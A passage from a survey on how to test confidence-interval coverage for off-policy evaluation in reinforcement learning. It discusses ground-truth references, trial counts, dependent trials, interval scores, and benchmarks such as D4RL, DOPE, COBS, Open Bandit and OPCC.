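In most other problems, the ground truth is estimated by the average return over many simulated episodes of the target policy, which has sampling error. Every trial uses the same estimate, so running more trials does not average this error out. If the estimate is off by a tenth of the interval's standard error, a method with exactly 95% coverage will have a measured coverage of 94.9%. Measured coverage falls to 92.1% if the estimate is off by half a standard error, and to 83.0% if it is off by a full one.

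A reasonable target is therefore a reference whose standard error is at most a tenth of the interval's. In the drug example, ordinary importance sampling with 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.044, so the reference needs one of about 0.0044, which requires simulating around 11,000 patients under the target policy. Datasets of 100,000 patients give intervals a tenth as wide, so the reference then requires 1.1 million simulated patients.

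The reference must also measure the same quantity that the interval estimates. With a discount of 0.99, episodes that stop after 100 steps leave out 37% of the total discounted weight. A method that correctly estimates the infinite-horizon value would then appear biased.

Simulation is less reliable for quantities that depend on rare trajectories, such as the variance of importance weights. In one problem in the survey, the exact variance is 73,000 at 32 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance can only grow with the horizon. The policy value is easier to estimate by simulation because researchers can run the target policy directly, without weights.

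A prediction interval has no single true value to contain, so a test needs new outcomes for each interval. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) generated 10,000 outcomes to measure the coverage of each fitted prediction rule, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times to find how often that coverage was high enough. Gan and colleagues repeated their experiments 100 times and reported the mean and standard deviation of coverage. The more coverage varied between repetitions, the less precise that mean is.

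### A reference with the same bias as the method

Dai and colleagues used a different kind of reference when they tested CoinDICE on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Each dataset had 25 trajectories of 100 steps, and the method used a small neural network. To allow for the network's approximation error, they used the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks, trained on the off-policy data, as the true value. The test can't detect any bias those networks share, because the reference would have the same bias.

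With 1,000 patients per dataset, the 95% intervals from the model that leaves out the drug almost never contain the true value, 0.70. But their measured coverage is about 95% if the reference is instead 0.55, the median prediction of many such models.

Dai and colleagues judged the importance-sampling intervals against a different reference, the median of many importance-sampling estimates. They did this to keep the comparison fair, but it gave the methods different targets. CoinDICE's more accurate coverage on Reacher therefore reflects how well each method measured the spread around its own typical estimate. It does not show which method's intervals contained the policy's value more often.

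Reacher is a simulator, so running the target policy would have provided a reference independent of both methods. To separate approximation error from sampling error, researchers can report how often the intervals contain the policy's value and how often they contain the estimator's average over many datasets. If the second rate is near 95% and the first is far below it, the problem is bias.

### How many trials are enough

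Each trial either contains the truth or misses it, so measured coverage has the standard error of a proportion. With true coverage $p$ and $N$ independent trials,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad N = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}$$

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) uses the second formula to plan studies. At 95% coverage, a standard error of half a percentage point requires 1,900 trials. If the coverage is unknown, 10,000 trials is a safe number, because the standard error is largest at 50% coverage. *Inference procedures in sequential trial emulation with survival outcomes* (2024) calculates that a standard error of 1.5 points at 95% coverage requires 211 trials.

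A test also needs enough trials to detect a method whose coverage is too low. The last column below gives the true coverage that a two-sided test at the 5% level would distinguish from 95% about 80% of the time.

| Trials | Standard error at 95% | Used in | Coverage detectably below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 points | Mandyam and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 75% |
| 50 | 3.1 | Mandyam and colleagues, other tests | 82% |
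| 100 | 2.2 | Wang and colleagues, bootstrap | 87% |
| 200 | 1.5 | Dai and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | Su and colleagues | 93% |

Distinguishing 93% coverage from 95% takes about 1,000 trials, so most of these studies could detect only large failures. Detecting those is often still useful, since several methods in earlier sections had coverage far below nominal. But measured coverage of 94% over 50 or 100 trials is weak evidence that a method is well calibrated.

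Mandyam and colleagues gave DR-PPI wrong behaviour probabilities and reported that coverage dropped once the error reached 0.01. Coverage at that error was 90%, or five misses in 50 trials, and a method with 95% coverage would miss at least that often in about one such test in ten. The drop is clear only from an error of 0.02, where coverage was 82%, although the steady decline suggests that it starts earlier.

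The healthcare simulation by Wang, Gao and Zha shows how noise can affect a conclusion even with 200 trials. With trajectories of 300 steps, the intervals missed the true value too often in datasets of up to about 220 trajectories. With 300 trajectories, they missed too often at lengths of up to about 400 steps. Both experiments include datasets of 300 trajectories of 300 steps, but coverage for these was adequate in the first experiment and too low in the second. The standard error of the coverage estimate is 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the difference.

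Measured coverage therefore needs its own error bar. The formula above gives a standard error of zero when every interval contains the truth, which greatly understates the uncertainty. A *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true coverage compatible with the count. For 48 successes in 50 trials, it runs from 87% to 99%. *marp* (2026), a paper on R software for modelling the times between recurring events, reports Wilson intervals with its coverage results.

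Two methods are best compared on the same datasets. If one has 95% coverage and the other 93%, detecting the difference takes about 2,200 datasets per method when each gets its own. With shared datasets, as few as 400 may be enough if the two methods' intervals mostly miss the true value on the same ones.

### What to vary

A method can have good coverage in one setting and poor coverage in another, so a test should include the range of settings in which people will use the method.

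The sample size should run from datasets where the method clearly struggles to ones where coverage has settled. For overlap, Kallus and Uehara used a convenient design in the Taxi problem. The target policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the behaviour policy mixed it with a policy from only 150 rounds:

$$\pi_b = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{150}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the data closer to the target policy. The target policy does not change, so the same ground-truth value can be used at every level of overlap. But changing the horizon usually changes the policy's value, which then has to be recalculated.

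Testing several nominal levels takes almost no extra computation, because researchers can compute 75%, 90% and 95% intervals from the same fit, as Wang and colleagues did for their bootstrap. A method whose errors have heavier tails than it assumes may do well at 75% and badly at 95%.

Misspecification means giving the method a model that is wrong in a known way. The survey includes a one-decision example in which the benefit of treatment depends on a patient characteristic, but the fitted model omits that dependence. With 1,000 records, the direct method had a bias of −0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.061. If its estimates are normally distributed and an interval uses the correct standard deviation, coverage is about 78%. With 4,000 records, the standard deviation halves but the bias stays the same, so coverage falls to about 34%, a decline that a test at only one sample size would miss.

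The same experiment kept the behaviour probabilities correct, so the doubly robust estimate stayed nearly unbiased. The survey leaves the opposite case, with wrong probabilities and a correct outcome model, for future work. A complete test would include these two cases and a third in which the probabilities and the outcome model are both wrong, because real analyses may have errors in both.

A full grid of four sample sizes, three levels of overlap, three horizons and two models has 72 settings, and running 1,000 trials of each requires 72,000 datasets. With 100 bootstrap resamples per dataset, that is over seven million fits, which is feasible for small problems but not for large neural networks. A practical compromise is to run the full grid on a small problem and a few well-chosen settings on a large one.

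Even if a method is perfectly calibrated, its measured coverage will differ from the nominal level by more than two standard errors in about one setting in twenty. A single low result is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration unless neighboring settings show the same pattern or the result persists in new trials.

### Trials that are not independent

Benchmarks often provide just one large dataset, and testing a method on random subsamples of it can give the wrong coverage. The subsamples share records, and they vary around the full dataset's estimate, which has its own error. Suppose each subsample contains half of the records, and the method is an ordinary 95% interval for an average. If the full dataset's average equals the true value, measured coverage will be 99%. If that average is two of its own standard errors away, measured coverage will be 78%. Drawing more subsamples makes the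 measurement more precise but doesn't remove the error from the full dataset's estimate.

Smaller subsamples reduce the problem. When each contains a tenth of the records, the corresponding figures are 96% and 92%. Using the full dataset's estimate as the ground truth also hides any bias that the estimator has at both sample sizes.

The DR-PPI interval contained its reference value in 49 of 50 runs on the MIMIC-IV hospital records. All 50 runs drew on the same records, so they can't be independent samples of patients. The result may show that the method is stable when the analysis is repeated, but the usual standard error for 50 trials doesn't apply.

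Evaluating many policies on the same dataset creates a similar dependence. Suppose researchers generate ten datasets and evaluate 20 policies on each, which gives 200 intervals. If misses on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of measured coverage is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{200}\,\bigl(1 + 19 \times 0.5\bigr)$$

This variance is 10.5 times as large as with independent trials, so the standard error is 5 points instead of 1.5. The 200 intervals contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. Testing different policies is still useful because it shows whether coverage depends on the target policy. But the error bar should come from the variation between datasets, and ten datasets are too few to estimate that variation well.

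### Tuning, failed runs and width

Most interval methods have settings, such as the size of a network or the strength of regularization. If researchers choose the setting that gives the best measured coverage, they use information that no analyst would have. Suppose ten settings all have true coverage of 90%, and researchers test each on 100 separate datasets. The highest measured coverage among the ten will average about 94%. Researchers should fix the settings in advance, choose them by a rule that uses only the data in each trial, or tune on some simulators and test on others.

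In their coverage test, Wang, Gao and Zha used a formula to set the size of the allowed shift in transition probabilities. In a later experiment on changing environments, they instead tuned that size until the worst-case value lay below the known true value. This tuning is a legitimate way to illustrate how the estimate converges, but it can't show that an analyst who didn't know the true value would have chosen a safe size.

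Leaving out failed runs can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method produces no interval on 20 of 200 datasets because a matrix is not invertible or training diverges. If 171 of the other 180 intervals contain the truth, coverage among them is 95%, but the method produced a correct interval on only 85.5% of all datasets. The failures probably come from datasets with poor overlap, where the intervals the method does produce are also least reliable.

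*marp* calculates coverage from the valid intervals and reports the failure rate beside it. In the terms used here, this method has 95% coverage at an answer rate of 90%. Both figures are useful if an analyst would stop after a failure. If the analyst would switch to another method, the test should also switch and count that method's intervals in the coverage.

Coverage is not very informative without width, because an interval from 0 to 1 for a survival rate always contains the truth and needs no data. The average width can also mislead, since a few very wide intervals may dominate it, as they probably did in the cliff-walking experiments with 50 trajectories. Dai and colleagues report the median of the logarithm of the width, which is less sensitive to very wide intervals. Reporting a median and a high percentile would show both the typical width and how wide the worst intervals are.

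### The interval score

Forecasters often combine coverage and width in a single number, the *interval score*. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ at nominal level $1-\alpha$ and a true value $\theta$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-\theta,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(\theta-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width, and the other two penalize a miss in proportion to how far the true value lies outside the interval. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 times that distance. If the true value is 0.70, an interval from 0.66 to 0.74 scores 0.08. An interval from 0.60 to 0.68 has the same width but misses by 0.02, so it scores 0.88.

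The score penalizes intervals that are too narrow or too wide. For an unbiased normal estimate, an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to each side has an average score of 4.68 standard errors. The average rises to 4.96 if the interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, and to 5.28 if it extends 2.576.

When estimates are biased, however, a good score doesn't guarantee good coverage. In the drug example, ordinary importance sampling with 1,000 patients has an average score of about 0.21 and roughly correct coverage. A method with a standard error of 0.010 and a bias of 0.015 has a better score, about 0.12, but its 95% intervals contain the truth in only 68% of datasets. Someone who wants estimates close to the truth might still reasonably prefer the second method.

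Another problem is that the policy value is a fixed number. A program that ignores the data and always reports the interval from 0.70 to 0.70 gets a perfect score of zero in this example, with 100% coverage. A real method can get a similar advantage if it pulls uncertain estimates towards a default that happens to be near the true value. Tests therefore need several target policies and simulators with different true values. Their scores also need a common scale, such as the range of possible returns, before anyone averages them.

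The heavy penalty also makes the average score noisy, because a few large misses can determine it. It makes sense to check coverage first and then use the score to compare the methods that pass.

### Testing against real outcomes

Simulators leave out many complications of real records, but a hospital can't run a policy thousands of times to learn its true value. The best available reference is usually the average result of a group of patients who actually received the target policy, for example in a later trial. That average has its own sampling error, so even a perfect 95% interval will contain it less than 95% of the time. If the estimate and the reference are independent, unbiased and normal, the expected rates are:

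| Standard error of the reference, relative to the estimate's | Share of 95% intervals that contain the reference |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 92% |
| Equal | 83% |
| Twice as large | 62% |

To allow for this noise, the analyst can compute an interval for the difference between the estimate $\hat J$ and the reference average $R$:

$$\hat J - R \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\text{SE}(\hat J)^2 + \text{SE}(R)^2}$$

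Suppose the hospital's records give an estimated survival rate of 0.70 for the policy, with a standard error of 0.044, and 58 of 100 patients survive in a later trial of the policy. The ordinary interval runs from 0.61 to 0.79 and excludes 0.58. But the trial's average has its own standard error of 0.049, so the interval for the difference between the two is 0.12 ± 0.13. This interval includes zero, so the trial result is consistent with the estimate.

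It doesn't strongly confirm it either, because with these standard errors the comparison would detect a bias of 0.10 only about a third of the time.

The formula needs roughly normal errors. For other kinds of interval, the analyst can compute a 97.5% interval from the old records and another from the trial. If both methods are valid and both groups have the same true value, the two intervals will overlap at least 95% of the time.

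In the MIMIC-IV test, Mandyam and colleagues did not account for sampling error in their reference, the average return of the higher-dose group. This hardly matters for the DR-PPI interval, which was 1.19 wide, but it could matter much more for their CP-Gen interval, which was only about 0.12 wide and described a single starting state. They list that state's true value as exactly 1. Each state has 20 measurements, so very few patients can share one, and the listed value may come from only one or a few outcomes.

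Even after allowing for noise, differences between the groups can make a valid interval look wrong or hide a real bias. Patients in a later trial may be healthier than those in the records, or treatment may have improved since. A trial that randomly assigns patients to two policies during the same period avoids this problem. The analyst uses the records from one group to estimate the other policy's value, then compares the estimate with the second group's actual average outcome. This requires the first policy to have given some patients each treatment that the second would choose.

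One such comparison is only one trial. A company that has run 200 randomized experiments on its website could repeat the calculation for each and divide each difference by its combined standard error. If the intervals are valid, about 95% of the results should lie between −1.96 and 1.96. The company can swap the two groups in each experiment, but this reuses the same records, so it should count 200 trials instead of 400.

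## What existing benchmarks test and leave out

A test of interval coverage needs many datasets from the same behaviour policy, target policies with known values, and a score for the intervals. The standard public benchmarks supply only some of these. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides the most widely used datasets for offline reinforcement learning, and DOPE (Fu and colleagues, 2021) adds target policies with known values. The Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS), from *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, generates new data on request. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides the records of two policies that ran side by side on a shopping website. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) introduces OPCC, a benchmark that requires a confidence score with every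 comparison of two policies.

| Suite | Data | Target policies | Ground truth | What it scores | Can it test an interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | One fixed dataset per task, typically a million steps | None supplied | Simulator | Return of the learned policy | Only with regenerated data |
| DOPE | Fixed datasets from D4RL and RL Unplugged | 10 to 96 per task | At least 1,000 simulated episodes | Absolute error, rank correlation, regret | One interval per policy and dataset |
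| COBS | Generated on request in eight environments | Set by the user | 10,000 simulated episodes | Relative mean squared error | Yes, with more repetitions |
| Open Bandit Dataset | Two logs in each of three campaigns | The two logging policies | Click rate in the other log | Root mean squared error | Yes, for single decisions |
| OPCC | D4RL datasets for seven environments | Four per environment | Simulated values for each query | Errors as the system withholds unsure answers | Not in its present form |

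### D4RL and its successors

D4RL pairs each dataset with a simulator. Researchers train a policy on the dataset, run it in the simulator and rescale its average return so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Fu and colleagues chose simulators partly because they considered OPE not yet reliable enough to judge policies on real records. They cite a 2017 advertising competition where OPE estimates varied so much, despite an enormous dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

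The D4RL score measures how well a learned policy performs. It doesn't test error bars, because the benchmark doesn't require an estimate of the policy's value before the policy is run. Researchers could add target policies and compute intervals for them, but with one dataset per task they would get only one interval per policy.

The tasks also differ from the applications where intervals matter most. Fu and colleagues note that D4RL doesn't explore random environments, such as healthcare and financial markets, in depth. If neither the simulator nor the policy is random, returns vary only with the starting state, so the task is a weak test of whether an interval accounts for sampling error. In the maze tasks, the controller that produced the data remembers which waypoints it has reached, so its actions depend on more than the recorded state. An analyst who estimates $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ will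 therefore get the wrong importance weights, even with unlimited data.

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench instead. Saturation means learning algorithms have little room left to improve on these tasks, but estimates of the learned policies' values, and the error bars on those estimates, can still be poor.

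OGBench's standard datasets contain one to five million steps. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) reports success rates over 50 episodes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, this gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is too noisy for a ground truth. The larger versions, with 100 million steps, are more useful for testing coverage. *Value Forcing* (2026) trains on random subsets of their trajectories. Researchers could split one puzzle task's 100,000 trajectories into 100 non-overlapping datasets of 1,000, the size of the standard dataset.

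Newer suites make it easier to generate data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) introduces OCBench, a set of simulated robot tasks with scripts that generate data quickly. The paper studies imitation learning, but *Value Forcing* uses OCBench for reinforcement learning, with 500 evaluation episodes per task.

*Minari*, a library from Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), is the most useful successor for testing intervals. It hosts 338 datasets, including a regenerated version of D4RL, and stores the environment's specification, random seeds and software versions with the data. The specification matters because a different time limit or simulator version can change a policy's true value. The generation scripts are public, so anyone can run one with new seeds to get a fresh dataset from the same source. The human demonstrations in the robot-hand and kitchen tasks can't be regenerated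 this way.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes the training and release of 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, along with their scores. The researchers used Minari's scripts to collect larger datasets for the Atari games and took the other datasets from Minari. The policies could serve as target policies, but tests should use newly generated data because the policies were trained on the released datasets. The researchers also found that subsets of tasks as large as the usual benchmarks can rank algorithms in conflicting ways, and a small suite could give similarly misleading results for interval methods.

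### DOPE and its three metrics

DOPE has two groups of tasks, RL Unplugged and D4RL. The RL Unplugged data come from agents at many stages of training, and the target policies come from offline algorithms that learned from those data, so the data and the target policies overlap well. The D4RL data range from random actions to human demonstrations, and the target policies are snapshots from separate online training. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the policies was 0.69 for RL Unplugged and 0.25 for D4RL.

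The benchmark's other two metrics are absolute error and *regret@k*, the gap between the best policy's value and the best value among the $k$ policies with the highest estimates. The metrics can rank methods differently. On the D4RL tasks, one version of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) had the lowest absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. On the tasks where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, no method had a low absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

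None of these metrics uses an error bar. Suppose two methods give the same estimates for three policies but report different intervals:

| True value | Estimate | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Both methods have an average absolute error of 0.023, a rank correlation of 1 and no regret, but X's intervals miss all three true values and Y's contain them all. If every estimate were 0.30 higher, rank correlation and regret would not change, even though both methods' intervals would miss every true value. The absolute error would rise, but it would not show whether a method's intervals were wide enough to cover the error, as an interval of ±0.40 would be for an error of 0.32.

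An average over tasks can also hide what happens when overlap is poor. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a correction to estimated visitation ratios on 12 combinations of D4RL dataset and target policy. The correction reduces the error in 11 of them. But when the paper groups the estimates by effective sample size (ESS), the correction reduces the error by 81% in the highest group and 75% in the middle one, and increases it by 17% in the lowest, where there is little overlap.

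DOPE's true values are precise enough for many interval tests. Fu and colleagues ran at least 1,000 episodes per policy, and more where needed to reduce the error bar to 0.666. If that is one standard error, it meets the one-tenth rule for any interval with a standard error of about 7 or more. Mandyam and colleagues' 282-wide DR-PPI interval for the HalfCheetah robot had a standard error of about 72. The obstacle is again the single dataset. The intervals for the 11 policies are all computed from it, so their errors are related, and one unlucky dataset could make most of them miss.

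### COBS: data on request

The COBS study compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from a small graph to the Atari driving game Enduro. The user sets the sample size, the behaviour policy and the target policy, and in some environments also the horizon and the amount of randomness. Each experiment runs ten times with new data, and the score is the mean squared error divided by the square of the true value.

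No estimator was best in every condition. MAGIC, which combines FQE with importance weighting, was the most reliable, coming within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions. FQE alone did so in 24%. On Enduro, none of the direct methods convincingly beat a plain average of the recorded returns.

The study found that importance sampling can be more sensitive to differences between the policies than to horizon length, which many researchers expect to matter most. It measures mismatch by the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the horizon, so a ratio of 2 over 10 steps and a ratio of 1.41 over 20 steps both give about 1,000. When the horizon was short and the policies were similar, lengthening the horizon made the errors about 10 times as large, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times as large. A test of intervals should therefore vary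 horizon length and policy difference separately.

COBS comes closest to a ready-made interval test because it already produces independent datasets, but ten repetitions are far too few to measure coverage. If a method's intervals have 95% coverage, all ten would contain the true value in 60% of such tests. With only 80% coverage, this would still happen in 11% of tests. The standard deviation of the ten estimates also has a typical error of about 24%, which is too imprecise for a good check on an estimator's reported standard error.

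To meet the one-tenth rule, the number of simulated episodes used to estimate the ground truth should be roughly 100 times the interval's ESS. COBS's 10,000 episodes are enough for an ESS of about 100, which the softer ten-step policy reaches with 1,000 trajectories. Larger datasets need more episodes or, in the small environments, an exact calculation.

The suite also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Every policy takes every action with positive probability, so any action the target policy takes could also appear in the data. The study lists missing overlap and hidden confounding as subjects for future benchmarks.

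### Two policies on a shopping website

The Open Bandit Dataset provides a real-world reference that simulators lack. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each recommendation to either a policy that chose items uniformly at random or Bernoulli Thompson sampling, which favored items that seemed likely to attract clicks. The dataset covers more than 26 million recommendations across three campaigns and includes the probability of every recorded action.

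Saito and colleagues estimate one policy's click rate from the other policy's records, then compare the estimate with the first policy's actual click rate. In the campaign with all items, the actual rate was 0.35% for random choice and 0.50% for Thompson sampling. Both policies served the same site in the same week, so the comparison avoids the differences between patient groups that made the MIMIC-IV test hard to interpret.

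The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE) over 200 bootstrap samples. With 300,000 records from Thompson sampling, the doubly robust estimate of the random policy's click rate had an RMSE of 0.048 percentage points. DRos, a version that shrinks large weights, reduced this to 0.032. With only 10,000 records, the direct method was the most accurate in two of the three campaigns, so the best estimator depends on the sample size.

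In the campaign with all items, the direct method's RMSE rose from 0.080 to 0.103 percentage points when the sample grew from 10,000 records to 300,000. Sampling error should have shrunk, so most of the error at the larger size is probably bias. An ordinary interval around that estimate would be narrow and centered on the wrong value, but RMSE doesn't measure this because it is calculated without intervals.

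The dataset could support a real coverage test with little extra work. Splitting the 12.2 million Thompson sampling records for all items into separate datasets of 10,000 would give more than 1,200 trials. At a click rate of 0.5%, each would contain only about 50 clicks, a demanding test for any method that assumes a normal distribution. The reference click rate for the random policy has a standard error of about 0.005 percentage points, which is small enough to check intervals from datasets of this size. For the women's campaign, the reference error for Thompson sampling needs to be recalculated, because the published ±0.056 is ten times what the stated formula gives.

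Even so, such a test would cover only two policies, single decisions and one website. Recommendations to the same user may also be related, so the trials might not be perfectly independent.

### Comparing policies with a confidence score

OPCC is the only one of the five suites that scores uncertainty directly. Each query specifies two policies, a starting state for each, and a horizon $h$. The system must predict which policy will collect more reward over $h$ steps and report a confidence level for that prediction. The starting states may be the same or different, so a farm manager could compare two irrigation policies under today's conditions, or compare how well one policy works under different conditions.

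Koul and colleagues built the queries for four mazes and three simulated robots in four steps:

1. Train new policies in the simulator and pick four of varying quality for each environment.
2. Collect starting states by running random actions, the trained policies and mixtures of both, so that many states lie well outside the usual starting positions.
3. For each horizon of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps, create 2,000 random queries.
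4. Estimate both values in each query by simulation, remove queries where they differ by less than 10, and keep 1,500 of the rest.

The scoring borrows from selective prediction. A system may withhold the answers it is least sure of, and a good confidence score makes it withhold mostly wrong ones. Suppose a system answers five queries:

| Confidence | Answer | Answer rate with this cutoff | Error rate among answers |
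|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.4 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The first metric, *AURCC*, is the area under the curve of error rate against answer rate. The curve starts at zero, and straight lines join the points. Here the area is 0.157, and lower is better. The second, the *reverse pair proportion*, is based on the number of pairs in which a right answer has less confidence than a wrong one. There is one such pair, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and dividing by $5^2$ gives 0.04. The third, *coverage resolution*, is the share of answer-rate bins that the system can reach. With ten equal bins, it is 0.5.

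The baseline system trains 100 models of the environment, each on a different bootstrap sample and from different random starting weights. Every model simulates both policies, the majority decides the answer, and the size of the majority sets the confidence. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the system answers every query, with ranges over the five datasets for each robot:

| Environment | Wrong answers |
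|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36% to 39% |
| Hopper | 26% to 28% |
| Walker2D | 15% to 17% |
| Large maze | 25% |
| Open maze | 11% |
| U-shaped maze | 8% |
| Medium maze | 2% |

The 100 models did only moderately better than chance on HalfCheetah, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The confidence scores offered little protection because, in most cases, no cutoff made the models answer some queries but fewer than half. This is probably because all 100 models agreed on more than half of the queries. If the HalfCheetah error rate rose linearly from the strictest cutoff to answering every query, the published areas imply that even these unanimous answers were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

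The results were also similar for every dataset. On HalfCheetah, the area was slightly better for models trained only on random actions (0.206) than for those trained on a mixture of medium and expert play (0.240), although one might expect the random data to make models less accurate, or at least less confident. Koul and colleagues suggest that the queries may be too varied for any of the datasets, or that the models generalize in similar ways, and that smaller datasets might reveal a difference. Larger ensembles, more elaborate models and a technique meant to increase disagreement in unfamiliar states did not consistently improve the results.

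### What the confidence metrics reward

Two of the three metrics favor systems that give many queries the same confidence. Suppose the system in the example assigned 0.5 to all five answers, so that it could answer either everything or nothing. Its reverse pair proportion would be zero, a perfect result. Its curve would be a straight line from 0 to 40%, with an area of 0.20, while random confidence scores would give an area of about 0.40 in a large set. The straight line is misleading because a system that answered a random half of the queries would still get 40% of those answers wrong, not the 20% the line shows.

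This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Koul and colleagues also tried a confidence score based on a t-interval for the average difference between the two policies across the 100 models. On HalfCheetah its area was 0.191, compared with 0.219 for voting, which they took as evidence in its favor. However, its error rate with every query answered was 0.373, so a constant confidence score would have had an area of about 0.187, half that rate. On the other two robots, its area was also close to half its error rate. The t-interval score's resolution was 0.2 on all three robots, the lowest in the comparison.

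The t-interval probably gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. Suppose 100 models predict differences between two policies that average 10, with a standard deviation of 20. About 31% of the models then predict that the other policy is better. But the standard error of the average is $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$, so the average lies five standard errors from zero and the confidence exceeds 99.99%. This confidence reflects how precisely 100 models determine the ensemble's average and doesn't account for how far that average is from the truth.

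Even a perfect ordering would not show that the confidences are calibrated. If the five confidences in the example were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, all three metrics would be unchanged, but the system would report at least 0.95 confidence in every answer while getting 40% of them wrong. Koul and colleagues deliberately give the scores no fixed meaning and suggest calibrating them afterwards. A calibration test would group answers with similar confidence and check whether, for example, 90% of those at 0.9 are right.

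Removing near-ties reduces noise in OPCC's labels, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test whether a system reports high uncertainty when two policies are nearly equal. Such choices are common in practice, and they are where reporting uncertainty matters most.

The filter also makes the results by horizon harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah, the error rate rose from 19% at 10 steps to 43% at 50, which Koul and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate as the models simulate further ahead. But the filter's minimum gap of 10 is a much larger share of the possible reward over 10 steps than over 50. In the mazes, where each step in the goal region earns 1, the filter as stated would keep a ten-step query only if one policy were in the goal region at every step and the other at none. At least part of the rise may therefore come from harder queries at longer horizons.

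### Interval tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers do test intervals, mostly for single decisions. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) computes 12,960 intervals, 2,160 for each of six estimators, and checks them against exact values. The direct method's intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time because they treated the fitted outcome model as fixed, as Pei and colleagues did for their sepsis interval. Importance sampling's coverage was close to the nominal level where overlap was good, but fell to 89% in one group of settings that the paper's overlap check had already flagged. This is good evidence for running such a check first. Weighted importance sampling's coverage was above the nominal level, but its median interval width was 20% of the policy value, compared with 12% for the direct method.

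*DOLCE* (2025) measures how the coverage of 95% intervals changes as more of the target policy's actions have no chance of appearing in the data, using 100 simulated datasets per setting. The same design could be applied directly to problems with many decisions.

An estimator's accuracy and the coverage of its intervals can also diverge. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports both for a new estimator and finds that the coverage of its bootstrap intervals deteriorates faster than its accuracy. The paper suggests that the estimator trades some coverage for smaller errors.

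*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluates policies that generate $N$ responses from a language model and keep the best one. For each repetition, it records whether the interval at a given $N$ contains the true value, and whether the intervals for all values of $N$ contain their true values. The second result matters to anyone who looks at every interval before choosing $N$.

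For sequential decisions, the evidence comes mainly from researchers testing their own methods on tasks they chose, as Mandyam and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. Their results are hard to compare because the tasks, overlap and sample sizes differ.

### A specification for adding interval tests

Minari and COBS already contain most of what a shared test would need. With the following additions, researchers could compare interval methods on sequential tasks.

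1. **Fresh datasets.** Fix the behaviour policy and run its generation script with new seeds, 1,000 times per setting on small tasks and at least 200 times on large ones. For HalfCheetah, 1,000 datasets of 100 full-length episodes come to 100 million steps, almost twice the size of Minari's whole collection, but the organizers only need to store the seeds and scripts. They should leave out human demonstrations, which nobody can regenerate, and D4RL's "medium-replay" datasets, which record an agent's training up to a medium level of performance. A new replay dataset would require retraining the agent, and the behaviour policy would change with it.

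2. **Fixed target policies.** Choose about five per task, with a range of values and at least one near-tie. They should choose actions at random to some degree. In DOPE, Fu and colleagues had to add artificial noise to deterministic target policies before they could compute importance weights, so those weights belonged to slightly different policies.

3. **Graded overlap.** Build the behaviour policy as Kallus and Uehara did for Taxi, by mixing the target policy with a fixed second policy, and let $\alpha$ be the target policy's share. No one-step ratio can then exceed $1/\alpha$. Over ten steps, the largest possible weight is 9.3 for $\alpha = 0.8$ and 1,024 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Over HalfCheetah's 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 even for $\alpha = 0.99$, so the suite also needs short tasks on which importance sampling has a chance. A final level should remove some of the target policy's actions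 from the data altogether. There, the right response is a very wide interval or none.

4. **Several sample sizes.** A method's advantage may disappear as data accumulate. In Wang and colleagues' two-state problem, the 28% advantage in width over resampled episodes at 50 trajectories shrank to 11% at 100.

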